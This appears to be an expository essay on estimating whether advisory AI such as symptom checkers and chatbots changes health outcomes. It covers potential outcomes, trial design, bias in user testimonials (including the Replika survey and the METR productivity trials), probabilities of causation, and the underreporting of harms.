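# Estimating Whether Advisory AI Changes Outcomes

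## What it means for advice to change an outcome

Advisory AI is software that gives advice to a person who then decides whether to act on it. A symptom checker asks about symptoms such as a fever or a rash and suggests possible causes and how soon to see a doctor. A general-purpose chatbot responds to the same concerns in prose, and clinical decision support shows alerts or suggestions to a doctor or nurse during care. Companies, hospitals and regulators want to know whether such systems leave people better off. Statisticians have a precise way to state this kind of causal question, developed largely for drugs, tests and procedures. It also applies to advice, with some complications, most of which arise because the person receiving the advice is free to ignore it.

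Suppose a man describes tightness in his chest to a chatbot one evening and gets a reply urging him to go to an emergency department. He goes, the doctors find a blocked artery and open it, and a month later he is well. Whether the chatbot changed the outcome, as he believes, depends on what would have happened without it. His wife might have been about to drive him to the hospital anyway. Or he might have gone the next morning, and the delay might have made no difference.

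### The outcome nobody sees

Let Y be 1 if the man is alive and well after thirty days and 0 if he is not. Let Y(1) be the value of Y if he consults the chatbot that evening, and Y(0) the value if he does not. These are his two potential outcomes, and the effect of the chatbot on him is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). A difference of 1 means the chatbot saved him, −1 means it harmed him, and 0 means he would have fared the same either way. Since he did consult it and did recover, Y(1) is 1. Y(0) is the counterfactual, his outcome without the advice, and his recovery is compatible with either value.

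Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference: nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch did it, presuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. As Holland points out, this assumes that the lamp has not been going on and off by itself. Such assumptions are often reasonable in a laboratory or a living room. They are not reasonable for a heart attack, because the man cannot go back to the start of the evening, with his artery in the same state, and try it without his phone.

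The statistical way out gives up on the individual and asks about a group. The average effect is the mean of the individual differences over a stated group of people:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E stands for the average over the group. Nobody can observe the differences on the left side, but an investigator can estimate the two averages on the right, the first from people who had the advice and the second from other people who did not. Most of the difficulty is in judging whether those other people are a fair stand-in.

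An average effect of zero can also hide large effects on individuals. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, imagine a family of twenty, all candidates for a heart transplant, and stipulate whether each person would live or die with and without the operation. Ten would die if everyone had it and ten would die if nobody did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the operation would change the outcome for twelve of them, saving six and killing six. A real trial of that operation, however large, would show no average effect and could not reveal those twelve. A chatbot that sends some people to hospital in time and talks others out of going could also have an average effect of zero.

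Good evidence that advice helps on average may settle very little about whether it helped a particular person. Holland writes that if effects vary a lot from one person to the next, the average may be irrelevant to a particular one, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". Investigators can narrow the gap by estimating separate averages for groups such as men over fifty with chest pain and women under thirty with headaches. If those averages differ, the effect is not the same for everyone. But each is still an average, which is different from the chance that the advice caused a given success. A regulator deciding whether to permit a system can mostly work with averages, provided somebody has looked for groups that it harms, but no data set can show whether the advice helped the man with the mended artery.

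### From advice to outcome

Advice changes a patient's outcome only if it changes what somebody believes, the belief changes a decision, the decision changes the care that follows, and the care changes what happens to the patient. In *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, Coiera (2019) describes a similar chain for health software in general, running from a user's interaction with a system through information, decision and care to outcome. He warns that a good result at one step may not carry over to the next.

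Advice can fail to have an effect at the first link because it contains nothing new. If the man was already sure the problem was his heart, a correct reply that agrees with him may change nothing. In the decision theory that Coiera draws on, information that changes neither a decision nor an outcome has zero value. Advice can also fail at this link if it is new to him but he doesn't believe it.

Advice can change what a person believes without changing what they decide. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) formalizes this by applying potential outcomes to the decision itself. Suppose a person can go or stay, and the software can recommend going, recommend staying, or recommend nothing. Each person then has three potential decisions, one for each case, which makes eight possible patterns. The software cannot influence someone who would make the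 same decision in all three cases. It can influence someone who would go only if it recommended going, for better or worse. The pattern may also depend on how the system arrives at its recommendations. For example, people take "go to hospital now" less seriously from an app that prints it under every question.

Advice that sends the man to the hospital may still not change the care he receives. His doctor has her own way of assessing chest pain and does what she would have done whatever had brought him there. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem with medical tests, which, like advice, help only through what people do with them. A faster test does not lead to earlier treatment if doctors distrust it and wait for the slower one. Finally, even better care may make no difference, because the treatment does not work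 or because the patient would have recovered at home.

Advice can also change outcomes without changing decisions. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues note that a test can reassure or frighten a patient whatever treatment follows, and there is no reason to think advice from a chatbot is different. An evaluation that measures only decisions will miss, for example, a month of needless worry caused by the advice.

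The chance that advice prevents harm is the product of the probabilities at each step, so it can be much smaller than any of them. Suppose a tool changes 10% of decisions, half of those changes are improvements, and one in twenty improvements prevents harm. The tool then prevents harm in 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of uses, or one in 400.

That figure does not yet subtract the harm the tool does. The other 5,000 changed decisions include some that make no difference and some that are mistakes. If 2,000 of them are changes for the worse, and one in eight of those causes harm, the tool injures 250 people and its net effect is zero. Even rare changes for the worse can cancel the good ones if each does enough harm. For example, persuading one person with a heart attack to stay at home can outweigh the benefit of many sensible referrals.

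Small net effects are also hard to detect. Suppose 2% of users would come to harm without the tool, and the tool lowers this to 1.75% while causing no harm itself. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 46,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial confined to the patients whose care the tool would improve, with harm falling from 10% to 5% among them, would need about 430 in each group. The treatment is equally good in both cases, but the tool changes nothing for nearly everybody in the first trial. This is why Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues warn that trials of tests often need samples several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments, and why a finding of "no difference" so often means that the study was too small to detect one.

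Measuring something nearer the start of the chain can be sensible, because events there are frequent and easy to count. But a change of a given size there does not always produce the same change in outcomes. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review of record systems in unscheduled care, points out that the probability of passing from one link to the next varies with the setting and the system. A 10% change in decisions could improve outcomes a great deal in a town where the hospital is quick and good, and hardly at all where the ambulance does not come.

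### Three choices that fix the question

"Does the chatbot work?" has no answer until somebody settles three things.

An estimate should specify whether it measures the effect of offering the system or of using it. A health service that puts a symptom checker on its website controls only the offer. If one person in five uses the tool once, and it prevents harm in 0.25% of uses, the offer prevents harm in 0.05% of people, assuming it changes nothing for those who never open it. The smaller figure matters for a budget decision, but a person who already has the tool open cares about the effect of use. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) measures the effect of the offer for professionals, defining the treatment as the provision of a recommendation, whether or not the decision-maker follows it. "Using it" also needs a definition. Hernán and Robins observe that an effect is poorly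 defined when a treatment comes in several versions that work differently, as when surgeons differ in skill. The same problem arises when a chatbot's maker replaces the underlying model halfway through a study.

The effect of advice also depends on the comparator, meaning what people would have used instead. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and the alternatives to a chatbot's advice include a web search, a nurse's phone line, a sensible neighbour and nothing at all. In an invented example, of 100 people having a heart attack at home, 70 reach hospital within two hours if they consult nothing, 80 after a web search, 85 after asking the chatbot and 90 after ringing a nurse. The chatbot therefore gets fifteen more people to hospital in time than consulting nothing, five more than a web search and five fewer than a nurse. All three figures are correct,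 but the useful one depends on what the chatbot replaces, which differs between a village with no clinic and a city with a free nurse line. Where it replaces a service that is already good, it may be enough to show that outcomes get no worse and that the new service is cheaper or easier to reach, as Coiera argues for video consultations. For a clinician's tool, the natural comparator is usually the clinician alone, though one can also compare the clinician and software together with the software alone.

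The last choice is which outcome to measure and over what period. A process measure records what somebody decided or wrote down, such as an appropriate diagnosis in the notes. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. The same advice can improve one without changing the other. The period matters because harms and benefits appear at different times. Sending more people with chest pain to hospital fills waiting rooms that night, may save lives that month, and may lead to procedures that some of them did not need over the following year. How the result is expressed also matters. In an example from Hernán and Robins, a risk that rises from one in a million to three in a million has tripled, but it has increased by only 0.0002 of a percentage point.

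### Making the comparison fair

Using people who did not consult the system to estimate the average of Y(0) can mislead, because people choose whether to consult it. Those who ask a chatbot about chest pain may be younger than those who do not, or more anxious, or in more pain. When such a difference also affects the outcome, it is called confounding. Holland shows that if the effect is the same for everyone, the raw gap between users and non-users equals the true effect plus the gap there would have been had nobody used the system. A larger sample does not remove that second gap. Suppose 98% of non-users are well after a month, while only 95% of users, who were sicker to begin with, would have been well without the chatbot. If the chatbot raises their figure to 96%, it has helped, but the raw comparison still shows users doing two points worse. If users were instead healthier to begin with,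 a useless system would look helpful.

Selection bias arises when the cases investigators see differ systematically from the cases they do not see. Suppose a company writes to everyone a month after they asked about chest pain, and also to a comparison group. The dead do not reply and the very ill seldom do, so the respondents in both groups look healthy and the company can miss a real difference in deaths. Decisions can also hide outcomes. A doctor who sends a patient home without a scan never learns what the scan would have shown. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* calls this the selective labels problem.

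Randomization deals with confounding by letting chance decide who gets the offer, so the decision doesn't depend on anyone's health. In a large enough trial, the two groups are alike, on average, in age, fear, illness and everything else that came before the assignment, including things nobody thought to measure. Hernán and Robins propose checking this idea by imagining that the staff had mixed up the groups and treated the wrong one. The expected result would have been the same.

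Randomization does not protect against selection that happens afterwards. If people drop out of one group because the advice annoyed them, and out of the other because they fell ill, those who remain are no longer comparable. If people volunteer before randomization, the groups stay comparable, but the average effect describes the kind of people who volunteer. Randomizing individuals also fails to capture effects that spill over from one person to another. If the chatbot sends thousands of worried people to the same emergency department, everyone there waits longer, including patients in the comparison group.

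Some people who are offered the app will never open it, and some in the other group will find a chatbot on their own. Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone by the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they used the system. People who ignored the app still count as treated, because dropping them or moving them to the other group would make the comparison depend on people's choices again and bring back confounding. The analysis therefore estimates the effect of offering the app, given how people used such systems in that trial. To estimate the effect of using it, investigators have to adjust for differences between users and non-users, much as they would without a trial.

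Hernán and Robins show that intention-to-treat results are not always cautious when a trial compares two active options. Many researchers assume they are, because non-use dilutes any effect. But if a chatbot and a nurse line are equally good and more people give up on the chatbot, the chatbot will look worse. When the concern is harm, dilution makes a system look safer than it is. If a system injures one in 100 of its users, and one in five people offered it use it, it adds one injury for every 500 people offered it. Finding no clear difference in injuries between the groups is then weak evidence of safety, and weaker still if nobody counted how many people used the system.

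## Success stories from users

The man with the mended artery will probably tell people about the chatbot. Stories like his appear in app-store reviews, company announcements and newspapers, often before anyone has run a trial. They have no comparison group, so Y(0) remains unknown. They also come only from users who chose to speak, which can be badly misleading, as a short calculation shows.

### Who speaks up

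Suppose a share p of users do well after consulting a system and the rest do badly. Those who do well tell their story at rate a, and those who do badly tell it at rate b. The positive share of all the stories is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 100,000 users have a health complaint that clears up within a week in half of all cases, whether or not they ask the system about it, so the system has no effect. If 5% of the users who recover post about it, and 0.5% of those who don't recover do, the 50,000 who recover will post 2,500 positive stories and the other 50,000 will post 250 negative ones, making 91% of the stories positive.

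The formula is easier to read as odds. The odds that a story is positive are p/(1 − p) multiplied by a/b, so a tenfold difference in telling rates multiplies the odds by ten, whatever the system does. With that difference, 81% of the stories would be positive even if the system cut recovery from 50% to 30%, and 96% would be positive if it raised recovery to 70%, a gap that readers of the stories are unlikely to notice.

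Estimating p from the stories requires the ratio a/b, which is seldom known. If a/b could be anywhere from 1 to 20, a positive share of 91% is consistent with any value of p from 91% down to 33%. Even if p were known exactly, the effect would still be unknown, because it also depends on the share of users who would have done well without the system. The number of stories doesn't measure the effect either, because it grows with the number of users. With ten million users, the useless system above would yield a quarter of a million happy stories.

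When the bad outcome is death, b is zero because people who die can't post about it. If a chatbot tells people with chest pain to stay at home, those who had indigestion may post their thanks for being spared a night in the emergency department. Every first-hand story about survival is therefore positive for any value of p above zero.

### Reviews set against trials

For a few products, researchers can compare the outcomes users post with those recorded for everyone in a trial. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) makes this comparison for the Atkins diet, which comes as a book of advice that readers can ignore. The paper uses 1,359 Amazon reviews of the book, 587 of which gave both a weight change and the time it took, and individual records from a trial that gave 77 overweight women the book and eight weekly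 meetings with a dietitian. At around six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) had lost 10 kg or more, compared with 19 of 71 trial participants (27%).

By the formula, those figures mean that if the decision to write a review explained the whole gap, people who lost 10 kg would have been about 35 times as likely to write one as people who lost less. The ratio in the invented example was only ten.

Paid or fake reviews could have produced the same pattern. The team reasoned that fakes would cluster around certain dates, such as the release of a new edition. They sorted the reviews, dated from 1996 to 2012, into ten equal groups by date and compared each reviewer's weight loss with what the trial predicted for the same length of time. The reviewers' losses were larger in all ten groups, by similar amounts. This check could miss fakes posted steadily over the sixteen years, but that seems a less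 likely explanation than people's reluctance to announce that a diet failed.

The same team looked at 552 reviews of four herbal and vitamin products for women trying to conceive. No good evidence shows that these products raise fertility in general, so the team assumed that they do very little, making this close to a real example of zero effect. Among people reviewing after about one menstrual cycle of use, 100 of 190 (53%) reported a pregnancy. In a German study that followed women from the month they began trying, 129 of 340 (38%) conceived in the first cycle. The gap was similar in the second cycle, but in the third it could have been due to chance. The German women should have been more likely to conceive, because the study excluded couples with known fertility problems and taught the women to time intercourse, while half of the reviewers who mentioned their earlier attempts had already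 been trying for a year or more.

De Barra repeated the exercise with conventional products in *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments* (2017). Reviewers of Benecol, a chew that lowers cholesterol, reported an average fall of 45 mg/dl, compared with 14 mg/dl in trials. For CholestOff, a rival product, the average was 30 mg/dl in reviews and 13 in trials. Reviewers of the slimming drug orlistat had lost about 10 kg after three months, while trial participants had lost two or three, according to Science News' *Online reviews can make over-the-counter drugs look way too effective*. De Barra used before-and-after changes for both reviewers and trial participants, so natural recovery and placebo effects should appear in both sets of figures and are unlikely to explain the gap. That gap was three to six times as large as the drugs' effect measured against a control group.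 Benecol also came out well ahead of CholestOff in the reviews, although CholestOff did slightly better against its control groups.

None of these comparisons isolates the decision to write a review, because reviewers differ from trial participants in other ways. Some may have been heavier to begin with, and they weighed themselves. Someone who reviews a diet after six months has usually stuck to it that long, whereas a trial's average can include people who lapsed early. De Barra points out that trials also tend to recruit the patients most likely to benefit, which should narrow the gap. He took the first products he found that met his criteria, so they may not be typical. The exact cause hardly matters to someone reading the reviews, since the writers are unrepresentative either way. But the ratio from one product can't be used to correct the stories about another, because it was 35 for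 the Atkins diet and about 1.8 for the fertility products, based on first-cycle figures.

Selective reporting can also make a worse system look better than a good one. In a mathematical model, de Barra's 2014 team replaced "well" and "badly" with a full range of outcomes. If d(x) describes how common outcome x is, and f(x) is the probability that a person with that outcome reports it, the average reported outcome is

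∫ x d(x) f(x) dx / ∫ d(x) f(x) dx

It has been proved that for any treatment with varying outcomes, one can construct a strictly worse treatment that has a better reputation under some pattern of reporting in which people with better outcomes are more likely to tell their stories. Suppose two chatbots have 100 users each. With the first, 75 users improve and 25 stay the same. With the second, 75 improve and 25 get worse. If everyone tells their story except the people who get worse, a quarter of the stories about the first chatbot will report no change, while all the stories about the second will report improvement. A system that mainly makes very bad outcomes less bad will therefore get little credit in users' stories.

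Readers do not seem to correct for any of this. In one of the team's experiments, people choosing between two diets strongly preferred the one with ordinary Amazon reviews to the one whose reviews the team had edited to match trial results. Advertising regulators worry about the same effect on customers and have their own rules on testimonials.

### Misjudging what would have happened anyway

If every user reported their outcome truthfully, the stories would give p, the share of users who got better, exactly. But users usually also say that the system made them better. That is a claim about Y(0), their outcome without the system, which they are poorly placed to know.

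Many health complaints go away by themselves. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) combined 37 trials, with 2,900 patients, that each randomized patients to a treatment, a placebo or nothing. Patients who got nothing improved 24% as much as those who got the treatment, and the placebo added another 20%. So a little over half of the improvement that treated patients reported came from the treatment. The share that occurred without treatment ranged from 45% for nausea and 35% for depression to about zero for insomnia. These figures are rough, partly because patients who know they are getting nothing may feel cheated and rate themselves lower.

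Part of that untreated improvement is regression to the mean, the tendency for a less extreme measurement to follow an extreme one. People look for help when they feel unusually bad, and on average they feel better afterward. *Not just spontaneous remission* (Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for patients applying for therapy over the internet. In the model, each person has a usual level of symptoms and drifts around it from day to day. If a person is D above that level today, the expected distance after n days is D × rⁿ, where r measures how stable the symptoms are. With r at 0.98, someone who asks for help at one standard deviation above their usual level will on average be only 0.56 above it after 29 days. If they had consulted a chatbot on the first day, almost half of the excess would on average have disappeared even if the chatbot had no effect.

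Huhn and colleagues followed 8,744 people at a Swedish internet clinic from first screening to the start of treatment, and on average they improved before any therapy began. If symptoms were mainly easing gradually, those who waited longest should have improved most, but waiting time predicted improvement only weakly. Much of the improvement seems to happen almost immediately. Some people may describe their symptoms as worse when they are asking for help, and the assessment itself may comfort them. Measurement error also contributes. A service that accepts everyone who scores above a cut-off lets in some people whose scores were too high by chance, and they will tend to score lower next time. A company that asks users to rate their distress before and after a chat can therefore record an improvement even if the chat lasts only ten minutes and has no effect.

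Placebo effects are harder to classify when the treatment is advice. If a chatbot calms someone down, whether the calm counts as an effect depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The user may also credit the chatbot with curing a headache that was already fading.

People misjudge how they would have done without AI, even when they are healthy and the outcome is simple to measure. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. The AI suggested code that they could accept, change or discard. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by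 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers recorded their own working times, and they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse, which nobody can record. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken that for speed, though the evidence on this point was mixed. Health workers and patients have been just as positive. A clinician in Kenya credited a decision-support tool with better care, and patients praised a symptom checker in a trial that found no effect.

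The slowdown may have been specific to early 2025 and to experts working on large projects that they knew well. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR considers these numbers unreliable, because a growing number of developers did not want to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. The cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged participation. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones for which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger.

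A developer who felt faster in early 2026 may well have been right, but developers also felt faster a year earlier, when they were slower, so the feeling is poor evidence in either case. In a survey of 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who were more familiar with the gap between belief and measurement, gave lower estimates of the value AI added than any other group. They may have been better calibrated, or they may have overreacted to their own findings. The survey was also subject to selection, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

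### The Replika survey

Some of the most dramatic success stories come from users of Replika, an AI companion app. In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used it for their paper *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024). Thirty of them, about 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that, on at least one occasion, it had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". In their summary, the researchers describe this as halting suicidal thoughts, which are different from suicide attempts and much more common.

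There is no reason to doubt that the thirty users meant what they wrote. The survey shows that some people in a crisis turn to a companion app and afterward believe it kept them alive. The users volunteered these accounts, so a direct question might have produced more.

The survey does not show that Replika prevents a suicide attempt in 3% of its users, which would be 750,000 of its almost 25 million users. It was open only to students who had used the app for more than a month, which left out anyone who had tried it, felt worse and deleted it. The researchers recruited by email from a list of users, so the sample included only people who chose to reply. Anyone the app had failed to help, or had encouraged to attempt suicide, might not have been alive to respond.

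The paper's "Comparison Group" is the other 976 Replika users in the survey. Comparing the thirty with them shows how people who tell this kind of story differ from other users. For example, 23% of the thirty reported feeling depressed, against 6% of the rest. But because both groups used Replika, the comparison cannot show what would have happened to the thirty without it. Many people who think about suicide never attempt it, and a student with no chatbot might have called a friend or a helpline. Replika also referred users to crisis lines when they typed certain words about suicide, so even if it did save someone, the reason may have been the referral rather than the companionship.

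Maples and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias and want further study before anyone draws conclusions about whether such apps work. Finding out whether they work would take a very large randomized trial, because suicide attempts are rare. Until someone runs one, the thirty accounts are compatible with an app that saves many lives or with one that saves a few and causes as many deaths.

### How many successes the advice caused

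Once a trial exists, one can go back to the successes and ask what share of them the advice caused. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. It is the chance that a success would not have happened without the advice, among people who took the advice and did well:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | advice taken, Y = 1)

Suppose a trial finds that 90% of people recover with the advice and 88% without it. Of every 100 people, 12 would fail to recover without the advice. It cannot rescue more than those 12, so it caused at most 12 of the 90 successes, or 13.3%. It must have rescued at least two, because only 88 people would have recovered anyway, and two out of 90 is 2.2%. In general, if p₁ is the success rate with the advice and p₀ the rate without it,

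max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

So of every 100 people who took the advice and recovered, between 87 and 98 would have recovered without it.

Those two success rates alone cannot narrow the range, because very different systems can produce them. At the lower limit, the advice helps two people in 100 recover who otherwise would not, and it harms nobody. At the upper limit, it helps twelve such people but stops ten others from recovering, so 90 are well in both cases. A company that credits its chatbot with 13.3% of the successes is therefore also claiming that the chatbot harms one user in ten. The lower limit is the exact answer if the advice never turns a success into a failure, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, but this is a strong assumption because advice is sometimes wrong.

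Knowing more about the patients can lower the upper limit. Suppose ten of the 100 are gravely ill, and one of them recovers with the advice and none without it. Of the other 90, 89 recover with it and 88 without. The advice can have rescued at most one of the ten, because only one recovers, and at most two of the 90, because only two would have failed to recover without it. The total is at most three, so the upper limit falls from 13.3% to 3.3%. The drop is usually smaller in real data. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which statisticians bounded a related quantity, the probability that treatment makes the difference for a patient drawn from the whole group. Dividing the patients by their recorded characteristics lowered the upper limit from 23.7% to 16.8%, while the lower limit stayed at zero.

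The 2.2% and 13.3% also depend on the trial's percentages being exact. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of two points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 4.7, so the lower limit of 2.2% could well be zero. Both figures also depend on everyone in the first group having taken the advice and nobody in the second having done so.

A further assumption is that people who choose the advice for themselves respond to it like the people in the trial. Tian and Pearl show how wrong this assumption can be with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In the trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, which suggests that the drug caused about one in eight of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug, and two in 1,000 of those die, against 28 in 1,000 of those who avoid it. Overall, 15 patients in 1,000 die when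 people choose freely, and 14 would die if nobody took the drug, so the drug kills one in 1,000. The people who chose the drug and died also make up one in 1,000 of all patients, so the drug caused all of their deaths. In the example, the terminally ill avoid the drug, so nobody who chose it would have died without it. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers, but the method also works with real ones, and for recoveries as well as deaths.

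The weakest assumption about testimonials is that the people who write them are typical of those who did well. If one success in twenty leads to a story, the 90 successes produce four or five. People may prefer to tell of narrow escapes, in which case most of those stories could come from the few whom the advice rescued. Or they may post about a problem that was never serious, within an hour of getting a clear reply that pleased them. Unless the storytellers are typical, the share of stories that correctly credit the advice could be above 13.3% or below 2.2%.

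### What stories are good for

A user's story can show how a system might work, even if it proves nothing about the average effect. For example, if a user writes that she was about to go to bed with a numb arm but called an ambulance because a chatbot told her to, investigators learn of a decision that advice can change. They then know which decision to record and which kind of user to recruit. The Replika accounts suggest that a trial of a companion app should measure suicidal thoughts and contacts with crisis lines as well as loneliness. The developers who misjudged how AI affected their working time may still have been right that it made the work less tiring, so trials should measure both time and effort.

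A single story can also be strong evidence of cause and effect. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, describe a child who came to a clinic with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse asked whether he had thought of the "mother's kiss". The mother blew into the child's mouth while the clear nostril was held shut, and the bead came out easily. The doctor was free to ignore the nurse's advice, and hardly anyone would doubt that it changed what happened.

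Glasziou and colleagues quantified that confidence. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it stayed in place for 720 ten-second periods before the treatment, then came out within ten seconds during it. They counted half a success in the earlier periods to avoid dividing by zero, which made the rate of success 1/(0.5/720), or 1,440, times as high during the treatment as before it. They suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect if chance alone would produce the result less than 1% of the time, because confounding rarely creates a difference that large. The ratios were only around 2 for hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where nonrandomized evidence badly misled doctors.

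The method works best when the problem is stable and the change is sudden. It works badly for conditions that fluctuate, clear up by themselves or involve a risk that may never materialize. These include most of what people ask chatbots about, such as colds, rashes, migraines, low mood and pain that might be a heart attack. The method would better suit a woman whose symptoms no doctor has explained in ten years. A chatbot suggests a rare disease, she asks for the test, and a week later she has a diagnosis. Ten years contain about 520 weeks, so the same calculation gives a ratio of 1,040. It would be unreasonable to insist that her doctors were about to order that test anyway. Her story may not show whether the diagnosis made her any healthier.

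A large number of users weakens even this kind of evidence. For one child, a 1 in 720 chance that the bead would have come loose by itself at that moment is small enough to dismiss. But if a million people ask a chatbot about a problem that has a 1 in 720 chance of going away by itself within the hour, it will do so for about 1,400 of them, and some will post about it. Glasziou and colleagues were wary of this in the case of the bead, since people report successes more readily than failures, so they looked for a series of cases and found one in which the mother's kiss had worked for 15 of 19 children. A chatbot's developer could similarly follow up everyone who asked about an undiagnosed illness in a given month, including those the chatbot sent for the wrong test.

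## Reports of harm and what they miss

Happy users tell their own stories, but a harm reaches a regulator only if several people each make some effort. Suppose the chatbot had told the man with chest pain that he probably had heartburn. He goes to bed, has a worse heart attack that night, and survives with a damaged heart. For this to become a useful database entry, somebody has to notice that the harm was avoidable, connect it with the chatbot, report it, and include enough detail for a stranger to work out what happened.

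### The reporting chain

The share of harms that end up as usable reports is a product of probabilities, each conditional on the step before:

P(noticed) × P(linked to the advice) × P(reported) × P(recorded usefully)

Suppose, using invented rates, that a chatbot's advice harms 1,000 people. Somebody notices 600 of the harms (60%), links 60 of those to the advice (10%) and reports 12 of the linked ones (20%). Only 6 of the reports (50%) contain enough detail to use. Now suppose a drug pump also harms 1,000 people, by giving wrong doses, and the four rates are 90%, 80%, 50% and 50%. The pump produces 180 usable reports, so a regulator who judged the two products by their usable reports would think the pump was thirty times as dangerous.

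Dividing the six reports by 0.006 would recover the 1,000 harms, but nobody knows the rates that precisely. If the linking rate could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, six reports could correspond to anywhere from 5,000 harms down to 500. The rates also change over time. A newspaper story that prompts doctors to ask about chatbots might triple the linking rate, and therefore the number of reports, in a month when the advice got no worse.

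With advisory systems, the hardest step is linking the harm to the advice. A faulty pump can be examined after it fails, but when advice does harm, the software has usually worked as designed and the user has made the decision. False reassurance is especially hard to trace because the harm comes from delay. If a chatbot reassures a man with chest pain and he goes to hospital the next day, staff see an ordinary heart attack. His notes may mention that the pain began the previous evening, but people put off going to hospital for many reasons, and few doctors would think to ask whether he had consulted a chatbot. He may not blame the chatbot either, particularly if it told him to seek help if the pain got worse. If he dies, the conversation may stay on his locked phone. Tests on invented cases can show how often a system gives false reassurance, but not who acted on it.

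Harm from unnecessary alarm is also hard to trace. If a chatbot frightens a healthy woman into having a scan and then a biopsy, she may get an infection from the needle. Her doctors will record the infection as a complication of the biopsy.

### Harm inside hospitals

Hospitals miss many harms to patients, even though they have staff watching patients day and night and systems for recording what goes wrong. For its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) found the harms first and then asked the hospitals about them. Its reviewers read the medical records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, all covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. They identified 299 harm events. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these and had captured only 94 in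 any incident-reporting or surveillance system. They had missed 49%, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. If all the unclear events were misses, hospitals missed nearly two-thirds.

In 46% of the missed events, staff did not think that what happened was harm, often because it was a known side effect or complication. They could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. In about one case in six, recording such an event was not standard practice. Staff said that their systems should have caught 8% of the missed events, and 4% came to light only after the patient had gone home. Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious events than temporary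 ones. With a chatbot, nearly all the harm happens at home, and much of it looks like the underlying disease.

HHS OIG's earlier *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) put the missed share at 86%. Some of the apparent improvement may be real, but the earlier study counted only events captured by incident-reporting systems, while the later one counted events captured by any kind of surveillance. Record reviews and real-time monitoring accounted for most of the 94 events that hospitals captured in the later study.

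Even when hospitals capture a harm event, they may not report it to an outside body. HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but they reported only five of those. They reported another seven voluntarily. HHS OIG could therefore trace outside reports for only 12 of the 266 harms, under 5%, not counting confidential reports to patient safety organizations. In one case, a patient with dying bowel tissue waited five days for surgery and died. HHS OIG's physician-reviewer thought the hospital should have reported the case to the state, but staff could not confirm whether they had.

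Even obvious injuries go unreported. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injury and hospitalization among their Medicare residents, according to a study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. A broken hip is easy to notice and to link to a fall. In the invented chatbot example, the rate at the reporting step was 20%, which may be too high for app users, who have no duty to tell anyone.

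### What reaches the FDA

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain harms involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five if the public needs protection quickly. The reporting rules cover harms from users' mistakes as well as from faults in the device.

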